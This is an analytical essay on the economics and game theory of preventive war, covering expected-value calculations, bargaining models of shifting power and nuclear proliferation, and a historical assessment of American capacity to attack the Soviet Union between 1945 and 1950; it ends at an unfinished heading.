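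The calculation for attacking a rival that already has nuclear weapons is similar, but the penalty for failure is much larger. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper mainly about competition in artificial intelligence, gives the break-even point for a nuclear first strike as πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0. Here π is the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal before it can be used, V is the value of doing so, D is the destruction if the attempt fails, and I is a further loss. If I is zero, a strike with a 90 per cent chance of success breaks even when V is one-ninth of D. With a 50 per cent chance, V has to equal D, and with a 10 per cent chance, it has to be nine times as large. Advocates of preventive war want to act early because failure against an unarmed rival means a loss of A rather than D. A is smaller than D, but they have often treated it as zero.

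It is unclear whether an attack makes a rival more or less likely to build a bomb. In *The Risk and Reward of Preventive Strikes Against Iran*, Eisenstadt (2025) notes the worry that the June 2025 strikes strengthened the Iranians who want a bomb. He adds that the strikes may also have given a better argument to Iranians who prefer to keep the option open without building one.

### How errors multiply

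Because s and q are multiplied, the uncertainty in each compounds. Suppose good analysts can say only that s is between 0.4 and 0.8 and q between 0.2 and 0.8. Their product then ranges from 0.08 to 0.64, an eightfold difference. If the yearly risk of war could be anywhere from 0.1 to 1 per cent, R also varies about eightfold, and the attack might avert anywhere from 1 million to 76 million deaths. With W at 20 million, the attack could be anything from a disaster to a great success.

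The errors are also likely to run in the same direction, because planners who are too hopeful about hitting the target will probably be too hopeful about how long the damage lasts. If they put both s and q at 0.8 when the true value of each is 0.5, their estimate of the benefit is more than two and a half times the true figure. The economist John Quiggin argues in *Incompleteness and the precautionary principle* (2004) that formal estimates tend to be too optimistic because they leave out possibilities that nobody thought of, and surprises in such projects are mostly unpleasant. One of his readers objected that peace can bring nasty surprises as well. Quiggin's argument is strongest for a wait of a few months, whose consequences are fairly easy to foresee, and weaker when waiting means letting the rival finish the bomb.

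Eisenhower doubted both q and R. In *Preventive War and the Epistemological Dimension of the Morality of War*, the American philosopher Randall Dipert (2006) writes that the main obstacle to attacking the Soviet Union in 1953 seems to have been that no single attack could remove the threat permanently. Eisenhower also believed that the Soviet leaders could be deterred, a view that Dipert says almost none of his advisers shared.

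### A certain cost and a speculative one

Posner concedes that when a state fights preventively, the chance that it would otherwise have been attacked is always below one, because the enemy "might have changed his mind". The state's own attack, however, is sure to kill people. R therefore depends on a forecast in a way that much of W does not.

Governments tend to underestimate W. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Nordhaus reviewed several past wars in *The Economic Consequences of a War in Iraq* and found that nations had consistently underestimated what their wars would cost. His own estimates for Iraq ranged from $100 billion to $1.9 trillion over the following decade. The 2026 war with Iran fits the pattern. Defense Priorities, an American think tank that favours military restraint, writes that the Trump administration apparently expected a quick victory and got a protracted war.

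A single raid can be very cheap for the attacker and still be a bad bet. Bilmes (2025) puts the American cost of the June 2025 operation against Iran at between $2.04 billion and $2.25 billion. That leaves out Israel's costs and Iran's dead, but it is tiny next to the losses in the example. When W is close to zero, the decision depends on A and N. With R still at 118 million, a raid that has a 50 per cent chance of delaying the rival by ten years averts about 10 million expected deaths. That gain disappears if a failed raid raises the later risk of war from 1 per cent a year to about 1.2 per cent, a change far too small for any intelligence service to detect.

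### The price of the precedent

N is especially hard to estimate because it depends on what other governments will do. The Office of Net Assessment study says that a major power can set a dangerous precedent by talking of striking first, and cites the British talk that preceded Japan's surprise attack on Russia in 1904.

Dipert doubts that N is large. He ran computer tournaments of the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to attack. Each gains by attacking a peaceful opponent, but both do badly if both attack. Some players used tit-for-tat, which answers an attack with an attack. Others also struck first when the opponent was going to attack within the next move or two, and sometimes struck first by mistake. The players who struck first often did better, and with some settings total destruction fell as well. But when much more than 10 per cent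 of the preventive attacks were mistaken, total destruction rose.

Dipert says this threshold was very sensitive to the payoffs he chose. The game is also less severe than real conflict in two ways that matter for N. No single attack can end the game, and players look only a move or two ahead, while a government has to judge what a rival will do with a weapon it may not have for years.

He also argues that renouncing preventive war altogether would encourage hostile states to build weapons undisturbed, so a precedent for attacking might save lives. The opposite effect seems at least as plausible, because a government that expects to be attacked before it has the bomb has good reason to hide the work and finish quickly.

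In *Consequentialism for beginners* (2004), Quiggin favours a rule against preventive attacks, even for people who care only about consequences. A perfectly rational government would do best to judge each case separately, but real governments overrate their own competence and the malice of foreigners, so their calculations are biased towards war. A reader replied that the rule would sometimes forbid an attack worth making. It would, but that justifies dropping the rule only if governments judge these cases correctly often enough, and Dipert's simulations suggest that they would have to be right about nine times in ten.

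### Can a large enough loss outweigh small odds?

Advocates can answer much of this by pointing to the size of the catastrophe. If a nuclear war would kill 3 billion people rather than 300 million, even a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent makes R about 146 million. If s is 0.9 and q is 0.8, an attack would avert 105 million expected deaths, far more than the 20 million it would cause. The arithmetic is correct, and it explains why a small chance of nuclear war deserves serious attention.

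But the same catastrophe also enters the calculation through A, and perhaps through N. Suppose that a failed attack doubles the yearly risk from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, which raises the 50-year risk from 4.9 to 9.5 per cent. An attack with s at 0.5 and q at 0.3 then lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.7 percentage points because it might succeed, and raises it by 2.3 points because it might fail. Overall, the attack makes nuclear war more likely, so it is a mistake whether that war would kill 300 million people or everyone alive. The better attack, with s at 0.9 and q at 0.8, lowers the chance by about 3 points after allowing for failure, so a higher death toll strengthens the case for it. A huge R therefore strengthens the case only for attacks that lower the chance of nuclear war, and makes attacks that raise it more harmful.

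Small probabilities are also very hard to measure. Since the first Soviet test in 1949, 77 years have passed without a nuclear war. If the yearly risk had been 1 per cent, the chance of avoiding war for that long would have been about 46 per cent. At 0.1 per cent, it would have been about 93 per cent. The record is compatible with either yearly risk, but which one we use can reverse the answer in the example.

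When the evidence is this thin, people tend to base their estimates on fear. The Office of Net Assessment says that a prudent and responsible leader is "very persuadable" by worst-case estimates. But if a sufficiently terrible outcome can justify an attack at any probability above zero, it can justify attacking almost any enemy. Satirists who answered Posner in 2004 proposed a war against malign Moonmen. *Invading the Moon* (2004), a post from the same dispute, grants that such calculations can teach something about the limits of the method, but says it is a stretch to think they settle what anyone should do.

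### The best alternative

So far R has stood for the expected loss if the attacker lets the rival arm and does nothing else. Hardly any government would do that when it could rely on deterrence, negotiate or impose sanctions, so the attack should be compared with whichever of these policies works best. R should therefore be the expected loss under that policy, plus the policy's own costs. If deterrence and an inspection agreement cut the yearly risk in the example from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent, R falls from 118 million to about 29 million. The most favourable attack in the table then averts about 21 million deaths and causes 20 million, so almost all of its net benefit disappears.

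Posner's own numerical example, which Healy (2004) quotes in full in *Posner and Becker Comedy Gold*, compares a preventive strike with an alternative, spending on defence. An enemy has a 50 per cent chance of attacking later and doing damage of 100, so the expected loss is 50. Spending 15 on defence would reduce that loss to 20, for a total cost of 35. A preventive strike today would cost 5 and eliminate the danger. Since 5 is less than 35, Posner concludes that the strike is justified.

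He used the right baseline but assumed that the strike always works and its effect lasts forever, so s and q are both 1. If s is 0.5 and q is 0.3, the benefit falls from 35 to 5.25, barely more than the cost. A penalty for failure of just over 0.5 would then make striking the worse choice. Healy ridicules the example for bearing no relation to the war then under way in Iraq, and lists some of the figures a real calculation would have needed, including the chance that Saddam Hussein had the weapons at all.

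Waiting is a separate option because it leaves a government free to attack later, whereas an attack cannot be undone. In a later essay, *Decision Theory and the War in Iraq* (2007), Posner describes an option as a way to put off a decision until more is known, and warns that it is worth little if waiting brings no new information. Before the invasion of Iraq, waiting would have brought new information, because UN inspectors under Hans Blix were still working there. Quiggin notes that the alternative in March 2003 was to let them finish.

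A state that waits to attack risks letting its rival build the bomb first. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe 2016) models a state that has imperfect information about a rival's programme and, if the two have made no deal, holds off attacking until the bomb seems close. In the model, the rival may get the bomb before the state expects it, or the state may launch a war by mistake.

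### Published attempts

Economists came closest to a full calculation with Iraq, though they were estimating the cost of an invasion rather than a strike on a nuclear programme. Hess reports that Davis, Murphy and Topel put the expected cost of the war at $125 billion in 2003 and the cost of the next best policy, continued containment, at about $19 billion a year. On those figures, the war would have cost less than seven years of containment. By 2007 the economist Gary Becker, replying to Posner's essay, was using a cost of $1 trillion, enough to pay for more than 50 years of containment.

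A later version of the study by Davis and his colleagues took account of Iraqi deaths and future dangers from Saddam's government, and concluded that the war might make sense. *Economic costs and benefits of the Iraq War* (2006), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, praises the work but doubts its assumption that leaving Saddam in power raised the yearly chance of a major terrorist attack by 4 percentage points. Over ten years, 4 per cent a year adds up to a chance of about one in three, whereas 0.4 per cent a year would add up to about one in 25.

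Studies of Iran have mostly weighed the considerations in words rather than numbers. Yadlin, Golov and Landau (2013), in *If it Comes to Force*, complained that a 2012 study by the Iran Project, an American group, dwelt mainly on the risks of attacking. They agreed that force should be the last option and preferred a negotiated settlement. Without numbers, it is hard to say how much weight the risks of attacking should have had. Formal models avoid this problem by leaving the values unspecified. Eric Posner and Alan Sykes (2005), in *Optimal War and Jus Ad Bellum*, use one to argue that under certain conditions the law should allow force against "rogue" states before an attack is imminent.

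Becker's method for Iraq was more practical. He accepted that nobody could measure the benefits, so he started with the cost and asked how large the benefits would need to be. The cost was a trillion dollars, which came to a little over $10,000 for each American family, or 200,000 lives valued at $5 million each. He doubted that Americans would think the war was worth that much. The same approach works for the weaker attack in the example, with s at 0.5, q at 0.3 and both A and N at zero. To justify 20 million deaths, R would have to exceed 133 million, which means a risk of nuclear war of about 1.2 per cent every year for half a century.

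## Bargaining when power is about to shift

A rival that fears an attack can offer concessions to avoid it, but an expected-value calculation leaves this out by treating the rival as a hazard that a state must either accept or remove. War destroys lives and property, so both states would usually do better to agree in advance on roughly the terms a war would produce. In his 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon asks why leaders who understand this still fight.

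Part of Fearon's answer is that leaders bluff about their strength and misjudge each other. The other part, which applies even when nobody is mistaken, is that a rising state cannot make a binding promise not to use its greater power later, because no court or police force can hold it to its word. Fearon calls this a commitment problem and argues that it drives preventive war.

### A two-period example

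Suppose two states dispute something worth 1 in each of two periods, such as the revenue of a province. The winner of a war in the first period gets it in both periods. The declining state would win a war with probability 0.9 in the first period but only 0.4 in the second, after its rival has armed. Fighting costs each side 0.1.

If the declining state fights now, it can expect 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.7, and its rival can expect 0.1 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.1. Together they get 1.8 out of a possible 2, so both would be better off under many peaceful divisions. For example, the declining state could take 0.9 in each period and its rival 0.1.

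The rival would break that agreement in the second period. By then it would win a war with probability 0.6, so it could get 0.5 by fighting and would not settle for 0.1. It would leave the declining state at most 0.5. Even if the rival concedes everything today, the declining state gets at most 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 from peace, which is less than the 1.7 it gets from fighting.

If the declining state's chance of winning falls only to 0.8, the rival could get just 0.1 by fighting in the second period. Peace is then worth up to 1.9 to the declining state, compared with 1.7 from war, so the two can avoid war. If the rival drove the hardest possible bargain later, it would still have to leave the declining state the 0.7 that state could get by fighting then. If the rival also conceded everything today, the declining state's total would be 1.7, the same as from war. If the rival instead kept only what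 it could get by fighting in the second period, the declining state would prefer war only if its later chance of winning were below 0.6.

The war is wasteful in every version of the example because it leaves the two states with a total of 1.8 instead of 2. Starting it can be rational for the attacker and still fail any test that counts both sides' losses.

### How large the shift has to be

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) gives a general condition under which bargaining breaks down: power shifts in one period by more than the two states would save by not fighting. He measures a state's power by what it can secure through force. In the example, the rival can secure 0.1 by fighting now and 0.5 by fighting later, a rise of 0.4, while peace saves only 0.2. If the declining state's chance of winning later is 0.8, the rival can secure 0.1 in either period, so the declining state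 has nothing to fear from waiting.

Speed matters as well as size. Spread over twenty years, the same decline would contain no single step worth a war.

Powell also considers a dispute that never ends, between states that value the future almost as much as the present. If war destroys a fraction *d* of the prize, the declining state attacks when the drop in its chance of winning, multiplied by 1 − *d*, exceeds *d*. A war that destroys a tenth of the prize requires a drop of about 11 percentage points, and one that destroys a fifth requires 25. If war would destroy half the prize or more, no drop is large enough to justify it. The model therefore supports attacking early only while war would still destroy fairly little of the prize, and by 1948 Russell privately expected a war that would ruin Europe, even though its purpose was to save it.

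### Fear of the peace

The attacker in Fearon's model "fears the peace it will have to accept" when its rival is stronger, rather than a later attack by that rival. His example is Iraq's seizure of Kuwait in 1990. Even if Saddam Hussein had gone on to take Saudi Arabia, he would not have invaded the United States, but he would have controlled enough oil to put pressure on it.

The Americans who wanted to attack the Soviet Union mostly cited the danger of a later atomic war. The motive Fearon describes can exist even when the chance of such a war is close to zero. It is a much weaker justification for killing large numbers of people, because the attacker avoids a worse bargain rather than a catastrophe.

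Fearon's main historical case is Germany's fear of Russia in 1914. A stronger Russia could have pushed harder in the Balkans without attacking Germany. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but he thinks such a promise would have been so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth making. He does not claim that this problem alone caused the war. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would give way over Serbia, and the fear of decline made them more willing to risk war if it did not. This fits Levy's view that the preventive motive works alongside others.

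Powell adds the case of Britain in 1939. As the British learned what Hitler wanted, they became surer that it was more than they were willing to give, and they fought. If ignorance of his aims had been the main obstacle to a settlement, war should have become less likely as they learned more. The example shows that better information does not always bring peace, although Hitler's demands are a poor guide to how a more ordinary government would bargain.

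A rising state can sometimes escape the problem by giving up part of its new strength. European powers did something similar in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries when one that gained territory let the others make compensating gains. A state with a nuclear programme might likewise accept limits on it. But a state that gives up a source of power weakens its position in the next negotiation. Fearon thinks this may explain why Finland refused to cede a few small islands to Stalin in 1939, even though refusing led to war. The Finns did not trust him to stop there. A government asked to surrender its enrichment plants also worries about what the other side will demand next.

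Powell describes another reason to attack, one that does not depend on a shift in power. Deterrence costs money every year, while a successful war might end the expense. He reads Eisenhower's 1953 letter to Dulles as expressing worry about the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely. This reasoning holds only if the war would remove the need for deterrence, and Eisenhower doubted that it would.

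### When the rival chooses whether to arm

In the models of Fearon and Powell, power shifts regardless of what the rival chooses. But a government chooses whether to pursue a bomb, and it may decide against doing so if it expects to be attacked for it. Debs and Monteiro (2014) build their theory on this point in *Known Unknowns*.

Their basic game has two players, a potential attacker and a target that may arm, and it lasts for two periods. It runs as follows:

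1. The target decides whether to invest in a weapon. The investment has a cost and brings no benefit until the second period.
2. The attacker receives a signal. If the target has invested, the attacker finds out with a certain probability. If it has not, the attacker never sees a false alarm, so seeing nothing may mean either that there is no programme or that the programme is well hidden.
3. The attacker either goes to war, which stops the investment from producing a weapon, or offers the target a share of whatever they are disputing.
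4. The target accepts or rejects the offer. It accepts anything at least as good as what it could get by fighting.
5. If there was no war, a target that invested now has its weapon. The two bargain again, and the attacker has to offer an armed target more.

What happens depends on how the target's gain from the weapon compares with the cost of the programme and the cost of a preventive war:

- **The gain is no larger than the cost of the programme.** The target does not arm, and there is peace.
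- **The gain exceeds the cost of the programme but not the cost of war.** The target arms, and the attacker puts up with it.
- **The gain exceeds both costs, and detection is likely.** The target does not arm, because the attacker would probably find the programme and attack. The exact condition is that the gain, multiplied by the chance of escaping detection, is no larger than the cost of the programme.
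- **The gain exceeds both costs, and detection is unlikely.** War is possible, and so is an attack on a target that has no programme.

The last case arises because neither side can follow a predictable policy. If the target always armed, the attacker would always attack and the target's investment would be wasted. If the target never armed, the attacker would have no reason to attack, and the target could then gain by arming in secret. So the target arms some of the time, and the attacker sometimes attacks even though it has seen no sign of arming.

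In this illustration, the weapon is worth 0.4 to the target, the programme costs 0.1, and war costs the attacker 0.2. The percentages come from Debs and Monteiro's formulas.

| Chance of detecting a programme | Chance that the target arms | Chance of attack when nothing is seen | Overall chance of war | Share of attacks that hit an unarmed target with no programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 57% | 67% | 71% | 40% |
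| 50% | 67% | 50% | 67% | 25% |
| 70% | 77% | 17% | 62% | 6% |
| 75% or more | 0% | 0% | 0% | No attacks |

Better intelligence reduces mistaken attacks long before it does much to reduce war. As the chance of detection rises from 25 to 70 per cent, the target arms more often, because an attacker that sees nothing is more easily reassured. At 75 per cent, the target stops arming and the danger disappears. Real governments would not see such a sharp threshold, because they do not know exactly how good their intelligence is. A broader and more robust result is that the threat of attack can deter a visible programme but often fails to deter a hidden one.

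In this game, attacking an innocent state is a reasonable gamble given what the attacker knows, which may help explain the invasion of Iraq in 2003. The target cannot prove its innocence within the game. If it could raise the chance of detection to 75 per cent by admitting inspectors, it would have a strong reason to admit them.

### Why more effective attacks cause more mistakes

Debs and Monteiro also study a version of the game that continues indefinitely. A preventive war then stops the target from arming for a fixed number of periods, after which it can try again, which is closer to what bombing does. In this version, the longer the delay an attack causes, the larger the share of attacks that are mistaken.

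Suppose a payoff one period later is worth nine-tenths as much, the chance of detection is one-half, and the weapon would give the target about 0.11 in every later period. The programme costs 0.25 and an attack costs 0.5. If an attack delays the weapon by only five periods, attacking is not worthwhile, and the target arms without being attacked. With a delay of ten periods, the target arms 35 per cent of the time and about 55 per cent of attacks are mistaken. With a delay of twenty, the target arms 20 per cent of the time, but the share of mistaken attacks rises to about 72 per cent.

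This happens because the threat of a more effective attack deters more targets from arming, while the attacker remains just as likely to strike when it has seen no sign of a programme. If an attack would delay a real programme for longer, it would remove more of the danger, but the threat of it also makes the programme less likely to be real. The calculation of expected losses includes only the first effect, so a longer delay counts entirely in favour of attacking.

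Debs and Monteiro show that a potential attacker may be unable to keep the peace by paying its target not to arm, even when both sides are very patient and expect to deal with each other for a long time. The payments make war more attractive, since a successful attack would disarm the target without them.

### When in a programme an attack becomes likely

A state that knows a rival is building a bomb still has to guess when the rival will finish. In Bas and Coe's (2012) model in *Arms Diffusion and War*, one state has a new weapon, and its rival has some chance of getting it in each period. For war to make sense, the shift in power must be larger than what the two states together would lose by fighting, and fairly likely to come soon.

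Suppose a state would win a war with probability 0.9 while it alone has the weapon and 0.4 once its rival has it too. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.1 in every period from then on, and a payoff one period later is again worth nine-tenths as much. With these figures, the state should attack only if the rival's chance of getting the weapon in each period is above about 7 per cent. Below that, the rival can concede enough in the meantime to make peace the better choice.

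In a real programme, the chance that the rival will soon have a bomb normally rises as the work advances, and so does the reason to attack. A state that could watch every step would therefore put off war until just before the rival succeeded. But the rival has good reason to hide its progress, even when everyone knows that the programme exists. A state that sees little of this progress may wait too long, either because the rival finishes earlier than expected or because no moment ever seems urgent enough to attack.

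Bas and Coe use this to explain why President Truman let the American nuclear monopoly end, although he had written a note to himself in June 1946 about dropping an atomic bomb on Stalin. American intelligence thought the first Soviet test would most likely come by 1953, with a small chance of one in 1951 or 1952. On that estimate, the United States did not need to fight or even rearm soon. The Soviet test in 1949 came as a shock, and the United States then built up its forces within about two years, which suggests it could have done so earlier.

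They admit that the same evidence fits a government that thought preventive war was not worth the losses or was simply wrong. Their explanation also requires evidence that American leaders meant to attack when the Soviet bomb was near, and preventive war never became official policy. Waiting may explain why the question did not seem urgent before 1949, but it does not explain what Washington would have decided if it had known when the Soviets would get the bomb.

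Bas and Coe's clearest example of a war over a spreading weapon comes from New Zealand. In the early nineteenth century, Maori tribes in the north obtained muskets from European ships and began attacking tribes to the south that had none. The fighting lasted almost 30 years and, by some estimates, reduced the Maori population by more than a quarter. Bas and Coe argue that the northern tribes wanted to use their advantage before ships brought muskets to everyone else. That is plausible, but muskets also made conquest easier, and tribes that simply wanted land or captives would have behaved much the same.

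War can also begin before either side has the weapon, if one side expects the other to get it first. Bas and Coe apply this to Israel and Egypt in 1967, when both had nuclear programmes. Some historians argue that Israel took Egyptian troop movements in Sinai as a prelude to an attack on its nuclear site at Dimona, and struck first. If they are right, Israel's attack, the standard example of a pre-emptive strike, was prompted by fear of a preventive one. Bas and Coe note that other historians dispute much of this account.

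### Watching a programme in the dark

In their 2016 model, Bas and Coe divide a nuclear programme into an early stage and a late one. The watching state sometimes learns which stage the programme has reached, and otherwise must estimate it. The state grows more worried with each period without news, because the rival has had more time to advance.

Suppose that in each period an early programme has a 20 per cent chance of reaching the late stage, and a late one has a 10 per cent chance of producing a bomb. After one period without news of a bomb, the watching state should estimate an 18 per cent chance that the programme is in the late stage. That estimate rises to 59 per cent after five such periods and 80 per cent after ten. At some point it may become high enough for the state to attack. If the state attacks at 80 per cent, one such attack in five will hit a programme still in its early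 stage.

One reliable report that the programme is still in its early stage resets the estimate to zero. Inspections are therefore valuable to both sides, even if they don't slow the work.

The estimate does not always climb so high. Suppose the early stage is slower, with a 10 per cent chance of advancing, and the late stage has a 20 per cent chance of success. Years without a bomb are then evidence that the rival has not got far, so the estimate levels off at about 44 per cent, and a state that would attack only at 50 per cent never does. The model assumes that everyone learns at once when the rival has a bomb, which is reasonable after a test but less so for a country like Israel, which has never announced that it has a bomb.

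Bas and Coe report that the historical evidence fits this model's predictions, contrary to earlier studies. The model is also a reason for caution about measures that slow a programme, because a rival may feel safer starting one if its slower pace lets the watching state wait longer.

The rival and the watching state can still make a deal. In a later paper, Bas and Coe find that this is possible only if there would be costly conflict without one, since otherwise the rival has no reason to stop. Deals are most likely when a programme is rudimentary or when it seems close to success. A late deal has to offer the rival more, but the watching state can also back it with a stronger threat, which is immediate conflict rather than sanctions. A rival that expects a generous late offer will refuse an early one and keep building. This is dangerous because the work that improves its terms also brings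 it closer to the point at which the other side would attack.

### What the models leave out

Most of these models treat a state as a single person with one set of interests. Powell shows that dropping this assumption can change the results a lot. Suppose a government has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of the prize. The country as a whole should accept any settlement that gives it at least 0.48 of the prize, and its opponent would concede up to 0.68, so there is plenty of room for a deal.

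Suppose the ruling faction keeps 80 per cent of whatever the country gets while it is in power and 20 per cent if it loses power. It has an even chance of staying in office if it settles and a 90 per cent chance if it fights and wins. It will refuse any share below about 0.71. The opponent will not concede that much, so war follows even without a shift in power between the two countries. A leader who expects a successful strike to help them stay in office may therefore attack even when doing so is against the national interest.

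Misperception can produce the same result. In the two-period example, a declining state whose chance of winning will fall only to 0.8 has no need to fight. If it wrongly believes that its chance will fall to 0.4, it starts a war that both sides could have avoided. Fearon notes that before war broke out in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at even. Japan knew more about both armies, but it could not easily correct the Russians without revealing how it planned to win. A state whose secret nuclear programme is going badly has a similar difficulty, because telling the truth would expose the programme and rivals might not believe it.

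Two-player models also leave out allies. The American planners of 1954 rejected preventive war partly because it would have lost them their alliances, and such a model can include this only as a higher cost of fighting. That is crude, because allies make their own decisions. They can refuse bases, restrain a state from attacking, or promise to defend it once its rival is armed.

Even a model that included all this would not predict when a war will start. In *War Is in the Error Term*, the political scientist Erik Gartzke argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear sites in the 1960s, and India considered attacking Pakistan's in the 1980s, but neither carried out an attack.

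## Whether an American attack could have worked between 1945 and 1950

In a bargaining model, the appeal of an early war depends on the stronger side's chance of winning it. The people who wanted to attack the Soviet Union rarely tried to estimate that chance. Most assumed that the only country with atomic bombs could win quickly. The number of bombs was secret, even from many of the officers planning how to use them.

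### The stockpile

Most of the figures below come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*. The last column applies a 48 per cent success rate from an Army Air Forces study in the War Department's *Atomic Bomb Production* (1945). The planners expected to lose 35 per cent of the bombers in the first attacks and about a quarter of the remaining bombs to land too far from the target.

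| Year | Bombs in stock | Built that year | Total yield (megatons) | Bombs on target at 48% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 2 | 0.04 | 1 |
| 1946 | 9 | 7 | 0.18 | 4 |
| 1947 | 13 | 4 | 0.26 | 6 |
| 1948 | 50 | 43 | 1.25 | 24 |
| 1949 | 170 | 123 | 4.19 | 82 |
| 1950 | 299 | 264 | 9.53 | 144 |

Gartner, in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, gives higher totals, from 6 bombs in 1945 to 369 in 1950. The two series probably do not conflict, because each of Gartner's figures is the average of two successive official ones, as a year-end estimate would be if the official counts date from midsummer.

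The United States stored its atomic bombs as parts. In early 1947 it probably had enough parts for seven bombs, none of them fully assembled. The political scientist Paul Avey writes in *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a chapter of *Tempting Fate* (2019), that in 1948 a crew of 39 needed nearly two days to assemble one bomb. All the crews combined could prepare two a day, so preparing that year's fifty bombs would have taken 25 days.

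### Bombers, crews and maps

From 1946 until mid-1948 only about 30 to 35 aircraft could carry an atomic bomb, all of them B-29s of a single group at Roswell, New Mexico. *Atomic Cowboys* (Battle, 2026) gives a lower figure of 22 for 1947. A B-29 could attack targets up to about 2,000 miles from its base, so it had to fly from Britain, Egypt or Okinawa to reach the main Soviet cities. The longer-ranged B-36 began to arrive in June 1948, but at first there were few of them and their crews had little experience.

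The overseas bases were poor. According to Battle, the Cairo-Suez area had one runway long enough for a B-29, and the Air Force considered the available British runways "inadequate for the B-29". Cargo aircraft would have had to carry the bombs from the United States in pieces, and many of those aircraft were busy with the Berlin airlift in 1948. Air Force leaders privately accepted that some crews would have to fly one-way missions.

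Finding and hitting the targets was just as difficult. Much of what the Air Force knew about Soviet cities came from interviews with former soldiers who had fought there, and the folders it gave bomber crews were often out of date. General Curtis LeMay took over Strategic Air Command, the force responsible for atomic bombing, in October 1948 and ordered a simulated attack. No crew hit the target. Over 303 runs, half the bombs would have landed more than 10,100 feet away. The 1945 planners had put the radius of destruction at Hiroshima at about 7,000 feet. If misses scatter in the usual bell-shaped pattern, only about 28 per cent of bombs would have landed within that distance of the target. LeMay dismissed the senior officers and retrained the crews, but this took several years.

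### What the war plans called for

American planners repeatedly wrote war plans that needed more atomic bombs than the country had. Broiler, a 1947 plan, called for dropping 34 bombs on 24 cities, including seven bombs on Moscow, when there were 13 in stock. Its planners expected to have at least 100. Halfmoon, the 1948 emergency plan, assumed that the first 70 bombs would destroy 72 per cent of Soviet oil production, but the stockpile that June was about 50.

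The American stockpile began to match the war plans only in 1949. Trojan, the plan for that year, called for dropping 147 bombs on 70 Soviet cities, which would have used up most of the stockpile. Strategic Air Command intended to attack the 30 most important cities within two weeks while its aircraft photographed the other 40 to find out where to aim. It planned to finish within about a month. Offtackle, which replaced Trojan, raised the total to 220 bombs on 104 cities. A Pentagon evaluation group studied Offtackle in early 1950 and found that Strategic Air Command could support only a third of the planned flights. The group also expected the command to lose half its bombers in a daylight raid or a third at night.

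All of these plans assumed that the Soviet Union had started the war. If the United States had chosen the date, it could have assembled bombs in advance, lengthened runways and caught the Soviet air defences unprepared. These advantages would have improved the odds of delivering the bombs but would not have increased their number.

### The Harmon report

In October 1948 Defense Secretary James Forrestal asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff what Trojan's opening atomic attacks would do to the Soviet war effort, including the will of the Soviet people to fight. A committee of six officers, two from each service, replied the following May in *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort Resulting from the Strategic Air Offensive* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949). Its chairman, Hubert Harmon, was an Air Force general.

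The instructions to Harmon's committee favoured the bombers. The committee had to assume that every bomb in the plan would reach its target area, because the Joint Chiefs were studying the chances of delivery separately. It also assumed a typical bombing error of 3,000 feet, less than a third of the error in LeMay's exercise.

Even so, they expected the attack to reduce Soviet industrial capacity by only 30 to 40 per cent, and not permanently. The bombs themselves would seriously damage about 20 to 30 per cent of industry, and the rest of the estimated loss would come from casualties, disruption and shortages. Oil refining would lose about three-quarters of its capacity and the production of high-grade aviation fuel might stop entirely, but electricity generation would hardly suffer. Of the 28 million people in the 70 cities, as many as 2.7 million would die and another 4 million would be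 casualties.

The committee also calculated the effects if only half the bombs arrived, which was close to the success rate that planners had expected in 1945. Deaths would fall to about 1.5 million, and the share of Soviet urban area with at least superficial damage would drop from 35 to 18 per cent.

The committee concluded that the bombing "would not, per se, bring about capitulation" or critically weaken the leadership's control. It thought the attack would convince most Soviet citizens that their government had been right about foreign enemies, and make them more willing to fight. It also expected a psychological crisis, but the Allies could exploit this only if their armed forces acted quickly. The committee thought the Red Army could still advance rapidly into Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East. Fuel shortages would weaken Soviet forces later, but how soon depended on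 how much fuel they had stored.

Despite these conclusions, the committee considered the bomb the only means of doing serious damage quickly and wanted the United States to use it early in any war with the Soviet Union. The Joint Chiefs broadly accepted the report in July 1949 but called the psychological conclusions "informed opinions" on a controversial matter. Battle adds that the Joint Strategic Survey Committee, which advised the Chiefs, thought the estimate of industrial damage too low.

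The planners had held some bombs in reserve for Soviet atomic installations, but Harmon and colleagues found that the United States knew too little about these sites to assign any bombs to them. They also had no evidence that bombing the 70 cities would destroy a significant part of the Soviet atomic programme. The first Soviet test came less than four months after their report. In the expected-value calculation, even if the attack had gone exactly as planned, making *s* equal to 1, *q* could still have been very small. To stop the Soviet bomb, the attack would have had to make the government give in, or an army would have had to invade and find the sites.

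### The Red Army's reply

The Soviet Union had no strategic air force that could threaten American cities, so it would have retaliated mainly in Europe. Avey puts the peacetime Red Army at about 175 divisions, with 30 to 35 of them already in Eastern Europe outside the Soviet Union, and says it could grow to 320 within thirty days. In March 1949 the British estimated that the Western powers could field about ten divisions. American intelligence rated a Soviet rifle division at half the combat power of an American infantry division, but that still left the Soviet Union with a large advantage.

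According to a policy paper President Truman approved in November 1948, Soviet forces could overrun all of continental Europe, and the Near East as far as Cairo, in about six months. In other estimates, it would take two months. Avey accepts that some of these estimates exaggerated Soviet strength and played down the difficulties of such an advance. But he thinks the West still could not have held Europe, and American planners at the time thought so too. They intended to withdraw to Britain and the Suez area, bomb the Soviet Union from there, and mobilise a new army to return later.

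An American attack meant to spare the West a worse war would probably have begun with Soviet forces overrunning Western Europe. Their advance would also have threatened the bombing campaign, because the bases near Cairo lay on its expected path and those in Britain would have come under air and missile attack. Counting only American lives would leave out nearly all of the harm from a Soviet occupation of France or Germany.

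### What winning would have required

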